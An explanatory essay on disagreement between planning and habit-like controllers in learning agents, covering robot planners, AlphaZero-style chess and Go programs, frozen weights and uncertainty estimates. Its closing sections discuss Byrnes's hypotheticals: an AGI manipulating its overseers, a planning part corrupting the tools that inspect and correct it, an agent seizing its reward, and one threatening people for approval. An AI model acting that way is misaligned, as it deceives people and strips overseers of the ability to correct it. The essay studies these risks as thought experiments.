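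According to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), the planner's stored actions become outdated later in training, so a policy network that stays close to them learns more slowly. BMPC avoids this by refreshing the plans, but the new plans can contain actions that the robot has never carried out, on which the model and the value network may again be wrong. *EfficientTDMPC* refreshes the plans and penalizes uncertain ones.

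*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) had described the mismatch earlier, calling it "actor divergence", and proposed the opposite remedy, keeping the planner close to the policy network. Lin and colleagues object that this restricts exploration. Results from Spieler and Behnke's planner, which starts with only five proposals from the policy network and adjusts each once, partly support this objection. The planner did better than the usual one with BMPC's strong policy network, but with TD-MPC2's weak one it averaged 433 on the eight benchmark tasks, compared with 367 for the policy network alone and 657 for the usual planner.

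### Values that are too low

The mismatch can cause underestimation as well as overestimation. Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2's value estimates on Dog Run were too high early in training but too low by the end. The errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues had reported.

Spieler and Behnke then controlled the dog with BMPC's stronger policy network and used TD-MPC2's value networks to predict the results. Value networks from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner predicted far too low a value, and almost the same one for every episode. Those trained with the usual planner also predicted values that were too low, but by much less. This is probably because a value network's estimates are unreliable for good behaviour missing from its training data, and the planner had added at least some of that behaviour.

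This fits the same general mechanism, since a value network can misjudge actions that the robot does not take. If it overrates an action, the policy network learns to favor it and the error enters the value targets. If it underrates a good action, the policy network rarely selects it, and only the planner or a random variation can show that the action works. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the full explanation is more complicated than steady overestimation, but their evidence on this point comes from a single task.

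### Whether the controllers agree or one copies the other

Under the convergence argument, two controllers calculate the same values independently, so their agreement is a sign that both are right. BMPC's policy network agrees with the planner because it copies the planner, including its mistakes. The reward plays no direct part in the network's update, much as in Bogacz's model, where the habit system learns only what the animal usually does.

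The learned networks also influence the planner, because the policy network proposes some of the plans and the value network rates the states where they end. If the planner could compare every action exactly and the value network were exactly right about the policy network, the planner would find an improvement whenever one existed. The planner and the policy network could then agree only when no action was better than the policy network's choice, so the Bellman optimality equation would hold and both would be optimal. A real planner tries a few hundred sequences at a time, so it may agree with the policy network only because it has failed to find a better action. On Balance Hard, BMPC scored 81 with its planner and 78 without it, so the two controllers were almost equal and both were failing.

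In TD-M(PC)², the policy network still learns from the reward through the value network, and the penalty only limits how far it can move away from the planner. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, treat the strength of this penalty as an adjustable setting. At zero, the policy network ignores the planner, as in TD-MPC2, and at the other extreme it only copies the planner, as in BMPC. Programs with intermediate settings learned faster and reached higher scores than those at either extreme, and they solved some tasks on which both extremes failed. This suggests that the policy network's own learning can add something that copying loses, although Lin and colleagues saw little sign of it in their two tasks. At an intermediate setting, the policy network will still depart from the planner wherever the value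 network rates another action highly enough, so the two controllers can still disagree in the best-performing version.

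## Chess and Go programs with and without search

Robot policies that copy their planner use a method from board games. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi the same way. Planner and policy should agree more easily here than in robots, because the rules of the game never change and the planner therefore has a perfect model. Both learn from the same reward, the result of the game, and the policy is trained to copy the planner over millions of games, but it still plays far worse than the planner.

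### One cycle of training

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives two outputs, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search looks ahead from that position. On each pass, or visit, it follows promising moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a new position. The network rates that position, and the search averages the rating into every move on the path.
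3. The program plays a move, favouring those with the most visits, and searches again from the next position.
4. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's visit shares and its estimate towards the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The search is the planner in this arrangement. The network's move probabilities can choose a move without any look-ahead, so they are a controller of their own. For a small chess program, Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule that picks the move to follow at each point in the tree. It is the move with the highest score

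$$Q(a) + 1.5\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here *Q(a)* is the average rating found below move *a*, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P(a)* is the network's probability for the move, *N(a)* is its number of visits so far, and *N* is the number of visits to the position. The second term steers the search toward moves with high *P(a)* and shrinks as their visits accumulate.

In AlphaGo Zero, training reduces the quantity

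$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The result of the game is *z* and the network's estimate of it is *v*. The sum is smallest when the network's probabilities *p* equal the visit shares *π*. The results come from games that the search played, so the network learns how a position turns out for a player who searches.

### Why the loop should end in agreement

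Suppose a position has two moves, worth 0.5 and 0.4, and the network gives the better one a probability of only 0.1. If those values hold throughout a search of 800 visits, the search rule sends about 56 per cent of the visits to the better move. A network that copied this share exactly would give the move a probability of 0.56 at the start of the next search, and the move would then get 83 per cent of the visits. Copying that share and searching again would raise it to 94 per cent.

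The network's move probabilities stop changing only when every move it still plays has the same value. The search then divides its visits in proportion to those probabilities, so training the network to copy the search changes nothing. As long as one of those moves is better than another, the search shifts visits towards the better move, and the network learns to play it more often.

Silver and colleagues therefore call the search a "policy improvement operator". Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, define this as a procedure that takes a policy and returns one that does at least as well from every state and better from at least one, unless the policy was already optimal. If the search met this definition, the network could match the search only by playing perfectly.

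A real search, like the robots' planner, meets the definition only approximately, because its ratings come from the network and it can miss a move. If the network gives the winning move a probability of 0.0001, the second term of the score is only 0.004 after 800 visits, so the search will probably never look at that move. The search and the network then both choose a worse one. To reduce this risk, Braun's program adds random noise to the probabilities at the top of the tree and forces some visits to neglected moves.

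### The gap in rating

Players' strengths are usually compared by Elo rating, which predicts match results from the difference between two ratings. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75 per cent of the time. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The network alone was still a strong player, rated close to the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 and searched using 176 graphics processors.

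Braun's chess program shows how the gap grows with the amount of search. Braun trained it for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then rated the network in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, limited to a fixed amount of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
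| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches supply half of the total gain. The later gains are smaller, but they had not reached zero at 100,000.

The table also shows two reasons for the gap. In training, the network learned to copy searches of 300 visits at first and 800 by the end. Judging by the rows on either side, a player using 800 visits should rate about 2,900, roughly 1,200 points above the network trained to copy it. The remaining 350 points come from searching more deeply in matches than in training. Even a perfect copy would lack those, because searches of 600 and 10,000 visits picked the same best move in only 72.4 per cent of positions.

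### Ratings from different pools

The strongest networks that choose a move in a single pass belong to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 191 million parameters, trained on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. In a tournament of networks, it achieved a rating of 2,374 by playing its most probable move. It reached 2,466 by evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the best, which is already a very short search and took about 20 times the computation. The best older network in the tournament, a DeepMind network with 270 million parameters trained on Stockfish's evaluations, reached 2,299 with the same one-move look-ahead.

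It is tempting to subtract 2,374 from the full engine's rating and call the difference the value of search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Leela's rating with search as 3,444, but that number comes from a computer-chess rating list with other opponents. Only differences within one group of players, or pool, have a meaning. As Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, explains, adding the same constant to every rating in a pool changes no prediction. DeepMind's networks show how far the pools diverge:

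| DeepMind network | Tournament of networks | Matches against Stockfish | Fast online games against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2,044 | 2,403 | |
| 136 million | 2,257 | 2,584 | |
| 270 million | 2,299 | 2,505 | 2,895 |

The middle column comes from *CHSM8* (2026). The columns differ by more than a constant, and the two larger networks swap order between them. Elo ratings assume that if player A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. Jones points out that this can fail, and rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. It may also fail for chess players with different weaknesses.

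Ratings from the same pool can be compared. In the pool of *CHSM8*, the chess network ChessLFM rose from a rating of 1,687 to 2,001 when it used its own search, though each move then took about 30 times as long.

### Why the copy falls short

A search spends all its effort on finding a good move in the current position, while the network has to choose moves in every position with one fixed set of weights, 6.32 million of them in Braun's program. Jones gives this as the reason computation is so effective when a program uses it at the moment of choice, since training has to improve the moves for the whole range of positions at once. The network has no separate entry for each state, so it doesn't meet the convergence argument's premise of exact storage.

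Braun also trained smaller networks to copy a larger one. The best of them trailed its teacher by 176 points when both searched 25 times per move and by 258 points when both searched 250 times. Deeper search did not make up for the small network's errors, because a better network guides every part of the search toward better moves.

Another cause is the training data. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), the positions in the training games came from moves chosen by a search. A network that plays without search makes weaker moves and soon reaches positions unlike those it trained on. The robot policies had a similar problem because their planner collected the training experience.

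The move with the most visits may also be the wrong one for a network to copy. A winning sacrifice can become a losing move if the player doesn't calculate the next five moves, so a network that plays without search might do better with a safer move, even when the sacrifice is the better choice with search. Similarly, in the cliff walk, the edge is the best route only for an agent that will not slip.

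### Retraining a network to play alone

Miłosz and colleagues removed both mismatches in an August 2026 study. They trained Leela's released single-pass network by self-play without search, rewarding it for wins and draws. The positions therefore came from its own play, and the reward measured how well its moves worked without look-ahead. A penalty stopped it from dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. Without any such penalty, the network came to give 99.9 per cent probability to a single sequence of opening moves.

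After 2,000 training steps, accuracy had risen from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on 100,000 chess puzzles, and from 77 to 81 per cent on forced checkmates in four moves. Playing strength barely improved, with the best of eight versions gaining 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3. That version beat the original by 361 games to 321, with 318 draws. Miłosz and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many versions probably exaggerates this gain.

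On the puzzles, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. The retrained network corrected 1,595 of these mistakes, but none of the 390 where the original had given the right move a probability below 5 per cent. A network that learns from its own games gets little evidence about a move it almost never plays, much as the greedy learners got none about an option they had dropped.

A comparison network trained directly on puzzle solutions solved 96.8 per cent of the puzzles but lost 258 points of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to training on positions from puzzles instead of the network's own games. The result supports their view that the source of the positions matters, although the puzzle network also learned from a different kind of target.

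Retraining adds far less than search does. In Braun's weaker program, 100 searches added nearly 800 points. So either 2,000 training steps were far too few, or the two mismatches account for little of the gap and most of it comes from compression. Miłosz and colleagues concede that such short training adjusts a network without remaking it, so the first explanation remains possible.

### Winning moves that the last layers discard

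Part of the gap between playing with and without search comes from positions where the network finds the winning move but does not play it. A network processes a position in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move a 15-layer Leela network would play if its processing stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The final output was correct in another 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters.

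Most of the lost moves were sacrifices, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the network finds the rest of the winning line. After each correct move, it gave the next one a probability above 50 per cent, so it did not decline the sacrifices because it was unable to follow them up. The internal signals that represent future moves also worked much as they did in the puzzles the network solved.

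In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's other output, which estimates the result, was better for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network played. The two outputs conflict even though they share all their main layers and are trained on the same games. Looking one move ahead would usually be enough for the network to choose the winning move over the one it played. This may partly explain why Monroe and colleagues' network played better when it rated the position after each move.

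Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play, because later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to the opponent's threats. When they changed the signals at one late layer to reduce the weight on those threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had missed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

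The training target was correct for these puzzles. When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on them, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the winning move. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. They most likely never did, so the network played with a caution that suits ordinary positions. The full engine finds the winning move with enough search, but it needs more visits because the network gives the move a low probability, which steers the search elsewhere. In the puzzles that the network solves, the last layer reduces the search needed. The override appears in several Leela networks, but the researchers tested its cause in only one.

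Without search, a chess network can miss a checkmate in one move. In a position from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The Leela network gives that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent, so without search it plays the pawn capture.

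### More training or larger networks

More training can replace search at a measurable rate, at least in a small game. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much computation in training made up for cutting search during play by a factor of about 15, and this held down to a search of a single position. At that rate, dropping a search of 64 positions takes about 34 times as much training. If the rate carried over to chess, which is only a guess, dropping the 100,000 searches of Braun's chess program would take about 18,000 times as much.

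Longer training improves a network of fixed size only up to a limit. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports on AlphaZero networks of different sizes trained on two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. As training increased, each network's rating approached a limit that depended only on its size. Larger networks play better, but the gains shrink. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, DeepMind's network gained 213 points when it grew from 9 to 136 million parameters and only 42 more when its size then doubled.

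Neither remedy alone closes the gap between programs with and without search, because a better network also improves the search. The full Leela engine gained more than 100 rating points when Monroe and colleagues gave it their new network. AlphaGo Zero's network without search almost matched an older program that used search, but it was far weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search.

The gap between programs with and without search has to close as both approach perfect play, because search can no longer improve their moves. Jones's best programs matched a program that plays perfectly on Hex boards up to 9×9. Training to perfect play on the 9×9 board took about three hours on one graphics processor. The computation needed grew sevenfold with each step up in board size, so if the trend continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 board.

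## Agents that act before their learning is finished

The convergence argument describes the result of learning that never stops. Agents act long before they reach that result, and many stop learning before they do. A conflict between controllers that more experience would resolve can therefore last for as long as people use the agent, or cause damage before it is resolved.

### Weights fixed at release

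Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers nearly always train a network in one phase and then hold its weights constant while people use it, as with large language models such as ChatGPT. Continuing to train on new data usually works badly, because the new data change the network either too much or too little. Developers commonly discard the old network instead and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

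Suppose the developers of the lever-pressing agent freeze it ten trials after the food has spoiled, with the model-free controller in control. The planner already assigns the lever a value of 0, but the lever's stored value is still 0.74, above the chain's 0.5. Seven more presses with learning on would have ended the conflict, for a total loss of 8.5. Instead, the frozen agent presses the lever on every trial, and after 1,000 trials in use it has lost 500.

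Language models in use today seem to be frozen in this sense. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton says that "the weights never change" while such a model is talking to people. The interviewer objects that assistants store memories about their users and learn from the text of a conversation. Discussing OpenAI's o3 in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes writes that a deployed model receives no reward, apart perhaps from occasional comparisons between versions and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Developers could use such ratings to train a later version, but that would not change a copy whose weights are fixed.

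The interviewer's objection does matter for an agent with two controllers. If the agent writes itself a note that the food has spoiled, a planner that reads the note has the one fact it needs. The model-free controller's stored values depend on the network's weights, so the note changes its choice only if the network learned during training to use such notes. Memory of this kind can therefore create a conflict between the controllers even when the weights are frozen, by correcting one and leaving the other unchanged.

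### A world too big to finish learning

Sutton and Javed think that an agent should never stop learning. Under their big world hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can store the right answer for every situation, so it has to approximate, and a good approximation suits the part of the world where the agent is now. When the agent moves to another part, it has to learn again. This contradicts the fourth premise of the convergence argument, exact storage, for agents of every size.

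Continued learning can help an agent even when the world's rules never change. For example, suppose an agent alternates forever between 100 trials in a north room and 100 in a south room, and the rooms look the same to it. In the north room the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and in the south room the rewards are reversed. After each trial the agent sees the reward each lever would have given.

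A learner that gives every past trial equal weight settles on a value of 0.5 for each lever, which is correct as an average. It earns 0.5 per trial, and no fixed choice of lever could earn more. A learner with a constant step size of 0.1 never settles on one answer and instead tracks the current best one. When it changes rooms, its lever values are close to 1 and 0, and they cross over after seven trials. It chooses the wrong lever on 7 of every 100 trials and earns 0.93 per trial.

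In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) showed that tracking can outperform every converging algorithm on a small task called the Black and White problem, even though the task never changes. They found the same in computer Go, with a program that corrected its estimates from later estimates, as Q-learning does. They also tried an algorithm that learns how large its steps should be. They report that it made a dramatic long-term difference to a tracking learner but only a small one on a comparable problem where the learner converges.

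Tracking makes up for a missing feature. If the agent with the two rooms remembered, as part of its state, which lever gave the reward on the last trial, a converging learner would choose correctly on 99 trials in 100. A defender of the convergence argument can therefore say that the agent just needs a better description of its situation, but according to the big world hypothesis, some useful feature will always be missing.

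Two controllers that both track can still disagree. In the two-room task, the entries cross over after seven trials with a step size of 0.1 and after two with a step size of 0.3. Controllers with these two step sizes would therefore choose different levers on 5 trials in every 100, however long the agent ran. Each disagreement ends within a few trials, and another begins at the next change of room.

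Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to state the hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the agent as a program that runs inside its own environment, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of it could in principle be an agent. The grid is always larger than the patch, so the agent always has limited capacity compared with its world.

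One proof shows that, in a particular setting, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The result depends heavily on the agent's goal, called interactivity, which is the amount by which continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning scores badly on that measure almost by definition. The proof doesn't establish whether a robot rewarded only for finished work would lose anything if it stopped learning.

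### Learning that fails by itself

An agent that is allowed to keep learning may lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88 per cent correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the network fails at new tasks.

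The most relevant experiment for the convergence argument used an unchanging task. A simulated ant with eight joints was rewarded for moving forward without wasting effort, and it learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy network in small steps. The average score rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, and it did not recover in the remaining 30 million. The friction of the floor stayed the same throughout, but the data changed because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes what it experiences.

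By the end, most of the network's units were dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input. A penalty on large weights reduced the decline, but it kept the weights so small that the ant could not commit to a good way of walking. A method called continual backpropagation worked better. At every step, it resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values like those they had before training. The curves for the ant are averages over 30 runs, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

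Later work has not removed the problem. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the usual non-linear deep networks struggled to keep adapting in their tests, while deep linear networks, which can represent far less, kept adapting and improved as they grew larger. Sutton is more optimistic. He told Sequoia Capital in an interview that the ideas behind continual backpropagation can fully solve the related problem of forgetting, though this claim is weaker evidence than the ant experiment.

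None of these experiments compared two controllers. But if the network that holds an agent's stored values loses plasticity, its errors at that point will stay, much as they would if its weights were frozen. According to the convergence argument, controllers will agree given enough experience, but the ant got worse with more experience.

### Disagreement as a measure of ignorance

Disagreement between controllers can be useful to the agent while it lasts. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) uses it to estimate the agent's epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data would reduce, unlike uncertainty about the outcome of a fair coin toss.

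Their agent has a learned model and a table or network of stored values, as most model-based agents do. From these it can estimate the value of a state in several ways. It can look the value up, or simulate one step with the model and look up the value of the next state, or simulate two steps, and so on. With *k* simulated steps the estimate is

$$\hat v^{\,k}(s) = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k + \gamma^k\, \hat v(\hat s_k)$$

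Here the *r̂* terms are the rewards the model predicts, *ŝₖ* is the state it predicts after *k* steps, and *v̂* is the stored value. When *k* is 0, the estimate is purely model-free, and it depends more on the model as *k* grows. Filos and colleagues measure the disagreement as the standard deviation of these estimates.

The table shows three estimates, without discounting, for pressing the lever and then entering the tray in the lever task. The agent's model learns at once that the food has spoiled, but the agent keeps pressing.

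| Moment | Stored value | One simulated step | Two simulated steps | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the food spoils | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agent sees the spoiled food | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| After 7 presses | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| After 17 presses | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| After 50 presses | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The spread jumps when the food spoils and fades as the stored values catch up. More generally, Filos and colleagues state that the spread falls to zero if the agent can represent the true model and the true values, and learning reaches them. An agent that checked the spread would have a warning on the first trial, but Daw and colleagues' rule does not use the spread.

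The first experiment used an empty grid of 25 squares with no rewards. The agent learned from 500 random steps, but Filos and colleagues removed every record of one corner square. The spread was larger there than on the squares the agent had learned from. An agent that always moved where the spread was largest was more likely to reach the missing corner than one that moved at random, and it did about as well as an agent with a full set of separately trained value tables. An agent that moved where the spread was smallest tended to avoid the corner. It still did so when the researchers raised the chance of a random move replacing the chosen one from 10 per cent, the level during learning, to 50 per cent.

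This second behaviour is what Filos and colleagues mean by acting safely. The grid contains no dangers, so the test shows only that the agent can stay away from the unfamiliar. The behaviour also depends on the random numbers that the researchers used to fill the tables before learning. At a square without data, nothing had corrected those numbers, so the model and the values disagreed. If every entry had started at 0, the two would have agreed about the corner, and there would have been no signal. In a later experiment on video games, the researchers added fixed random networks to the agent's predictions to encourage disagreement in places it had not visited.

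That experiment used five games with many levels. After 100 million frames of training, the spread was low on the levels the agent had trained on and higher on new ones. Training on more levels lowered the spread and raised the scores on new ones.

Filos and colleagues tested exploration with a simulated walking robot and Dreamer, a program that learns its behaviour inside its own model. They made the task harder by setting every reward below a threshold to zero, so clumsy walking earned no reward to learn from. The maximum score is 1,000, and each figure is the average of three runs.

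| Threshold | Dreamer | Planning with the average estimate | Average plus spread | Same, with separately trained value networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 720 | 860 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 570 | 690 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 210 | 330 | 280 |

Seeking disagreement helped on all three harder versions without requiring extra networks. Planning alone does not explain the improvement, because Dreamer with planning but without the multiple estimates scored only 540, 240 and 40 on them. Every method did badly at the highest threshold, and with three runs the difference between 330 and 280 means little.

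The last experiment used the disagreement more simply, by averaging it out. Filos and colleagues had the agent plan with stored values in five small games modelled on Atari titles, and varied which value estimate it used.

| Game | One simulated step | Five simulated steps | Average of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 15.1 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| Breakout | 13.8 | 4.2 | 22.0 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
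| Seaquest | 4.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Space Invaders | 53.9 | 28.6 | 97.3 |

The average was clearly best in four games and tied with the one-step estimate in Freeway. Relying on five simulated steps was worst in every game, probably because the model's errors add up with each step.

A small disagreement does not show that the model and the values are right, although a large one shows that at least one of them is wrong. In the earlier example of two rooms described by a single feature, the planner and the model-free learner settled on the same wrong values. Every estimate in the formula above would give those values, so the spread would be zero. Training one controller to copy the other would also shrink the spread without making either more accurate. Because two wrong answers can match, Filos and colleagues avoid training the model and values merely to match each other, and they rely on real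 data to correct both.

### One choice that cannot be taken back

A wrong press in the lever task reduces the reward by 0.5, and the next trial starts fresh. If pressing the lever after the food had spoiled instead jammed the chain permanently, the first wrong press would leave the agent with no reward on every later trial, a loss of 500 over 1,000 trials and 5,000 over 10,000. The loss would be the same whether the conflict between controllers lasted one trial or seventeen.

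More experience cannot resolve this conflict in time, because the first press does the damage. The convergence theorem does not cover such worlds, because the agent can't keep trying every action in a state it can never return to. Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* depends on the same condition.

Games and simulators avoid this problem by resetting. The walker that falls off the cliff loses 100 and returns to the start, and after enough falls it can learn to keep away. An agent could learn about the jammed chain in the same way if its training included the jam and a reset. Replay would also work, since simulated presses leave the real chain intact.

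An agent could use the spread among its estimates to protect itself. On the first trial after the food spoils, the three estimates for the lever are 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.67 and a spread of 0.47. An agent that subtracts the spread from the average rates the lever at 0.20 and pulls the chain. An agent that adds it rates the lever at 1.14 and presses. Adding the spread makes sense where mistakes do little harm and subtracting it where they are permanent, but the size of the spread doesn't show which case applies. The weight on the spread also matters. With a weight of 0.1, which Filos and colleagues found best for exploration with the walking robot, the cautious agent would rate the lever at 0.62, press it and jam the chain.

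A choice can also have lasting effects without breaking anything, if it determines what the agent experiences next. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms on its first day and stays there. The best action gives a reward of 1 per trial in one room and 0.5 in the other. The planner prefers the better room, but the model-free controller prefers the worse one and makes the choice. After a few hundred trials in the worse room, the two controllers agree about everything in it. Someone who tested the agent for conflict at that point would find none, but the agent would still get 0.5 less reward per trial because its controllers disagreed about that first choice.

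Steve Byrnes worries about a much larger version of this in his 2021 post *Reward Is Not Enough*. Byrnes imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities, trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network works on the design, and another chooses what to say to the people in charge. If a single reward trains both parts, the AGI may choose its words to get the panel built, even if that means manipulating people. Byrnes would therefore give the part that chooses words a separate reward for clear and honest communication, which deliberately breaks the first premise of the convergence argument.

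Separate rewards create a new risk, since the planning part might try to undermine the others. According to Byrnes, the planning part is too incompetent to interfere early in training. Late in training, if all goes well, the AGI understands how it is built and accepts it, including the parts that do not share its aims. Byrnes calls any gap between these two periods the "Fraught Valley", when the AGI can corrupt the tools that inspect and correct it but does not yet have the motives its designers intended.

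The valley may be short, and further training might have removed the conflict in it. But if the planning part disables the tools during that time, that training never happens. Byrnes wants to narrow the valley from both sides, by making the tools harder to corrupt and by instilling good motives earlier. The argument is a thought experiment that assumes a lot about how an AGI would work. It follows the same logic as the jammed chain, with the means of correction in place of the food.

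### Whether a passing conflict is a real one

One view is that a conflict between controllers is only an estimation error if further learning would remove it. Filos and colleagues treat the gap between model and values as missing knowledge, and Daw and colleagues' phrase about controllers "pursuing identical rational ends" suggests a similar view. On this view, a controller that presses the lever for spoiled food does so because it has stored a wrong value, not because it prefers spoiled food, and correcting that value would resolve the conflict.

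Byrnes also traces conflict to missing knowledge, but considers it a normal part of how an agent works. In the comments under *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes argues that an agent cannot have one complete and consistent account of a complicated world. It has many partial patterns, each supported by a little evidence, and they conflict with one another. If the agent's desires form in the same way, "subagents working against each other" are to be expected and may be inevitable. Any one conflict might end, but an agent that never knows everything will always have others.

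Some of the conflicts in the post would never go away. Byrnes knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but turns back because the brainstem, the ancient part at the base of the brain, reacts as if it were dangerous. Byrnes believes that the brainstem learns little or nothing, so no number of safe crossings would change its reaction. In songbirds, according to Byrnes, one part of the brain learns how to sing and receives more reward the better the song sounds. Another part controls how much the bird practises, and receives more reward for practice the worse the song sounds.

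A reader objected that the two rewards are a shortcut. Given a large enough brain and enough time, a bird with a single reward for good singing would notice that practice improves its singing and work out that more practice brings more reward. This is the convergence argument in another form. Byrnes answered with the case of an agent that seizes its own reward signal. Such an agent by definition receives a very high reward, so no amount of learning from reward could teach it that this was a mistake. The reader later withdrew most of the objection. Byrnes's answer shows that some faults lie in the reward itself, and learning from that reward cannot correct them. It does not refute the point about the bird, because a patient enough learner might well discover practice.

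A conflict between two controllers is an error of estimate if they would stop choosing differently once both had complete and correct information, regardless of how long the conflict lasts. The agent that its developers froze at trial ten is in conflict for the rest of its life, but the conflict is purely an error because seven more presses would have removed it. Two controllers with different discount factors might conflict over only one choice before the agent shuts down, but they would still choose differently with complete and correct information.

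The test is useful because the two causes have different remedies. More data or a corrected model can fix an estimation error, but the designer has to decide how to resolve a difference in discounting. The test is a poor guide to the harm, though. The controller that jams the chain has made an estimation error, and the loss is as permanent as if the controller had intended the damage. An observer also cannot always apply the test in time, because a slow learner and a controller that actually prefers the lever behave identically for 17 trials.

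Calling the slower controller's value an error also assumes that the reward is the right standard. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes learning as a process that makes an AGI's motives match its reward ever more closely. If the reward has flaws, a very close match is dangerous, because the AGI will exploit them. Byrnes's example is an AGI that is rewarded partly for human approval and kidnaps people's families to get it. Suppose the planner in such an agent has worked out that a threat would bring approval, while the model-free controller, which has only ever received approval for good work, still prefers to do the work. Judged by their shared reward, the model-free controller is mistaken. More learning would end the conflict by teaching it to make threats, which would make the people around the agent less safe.
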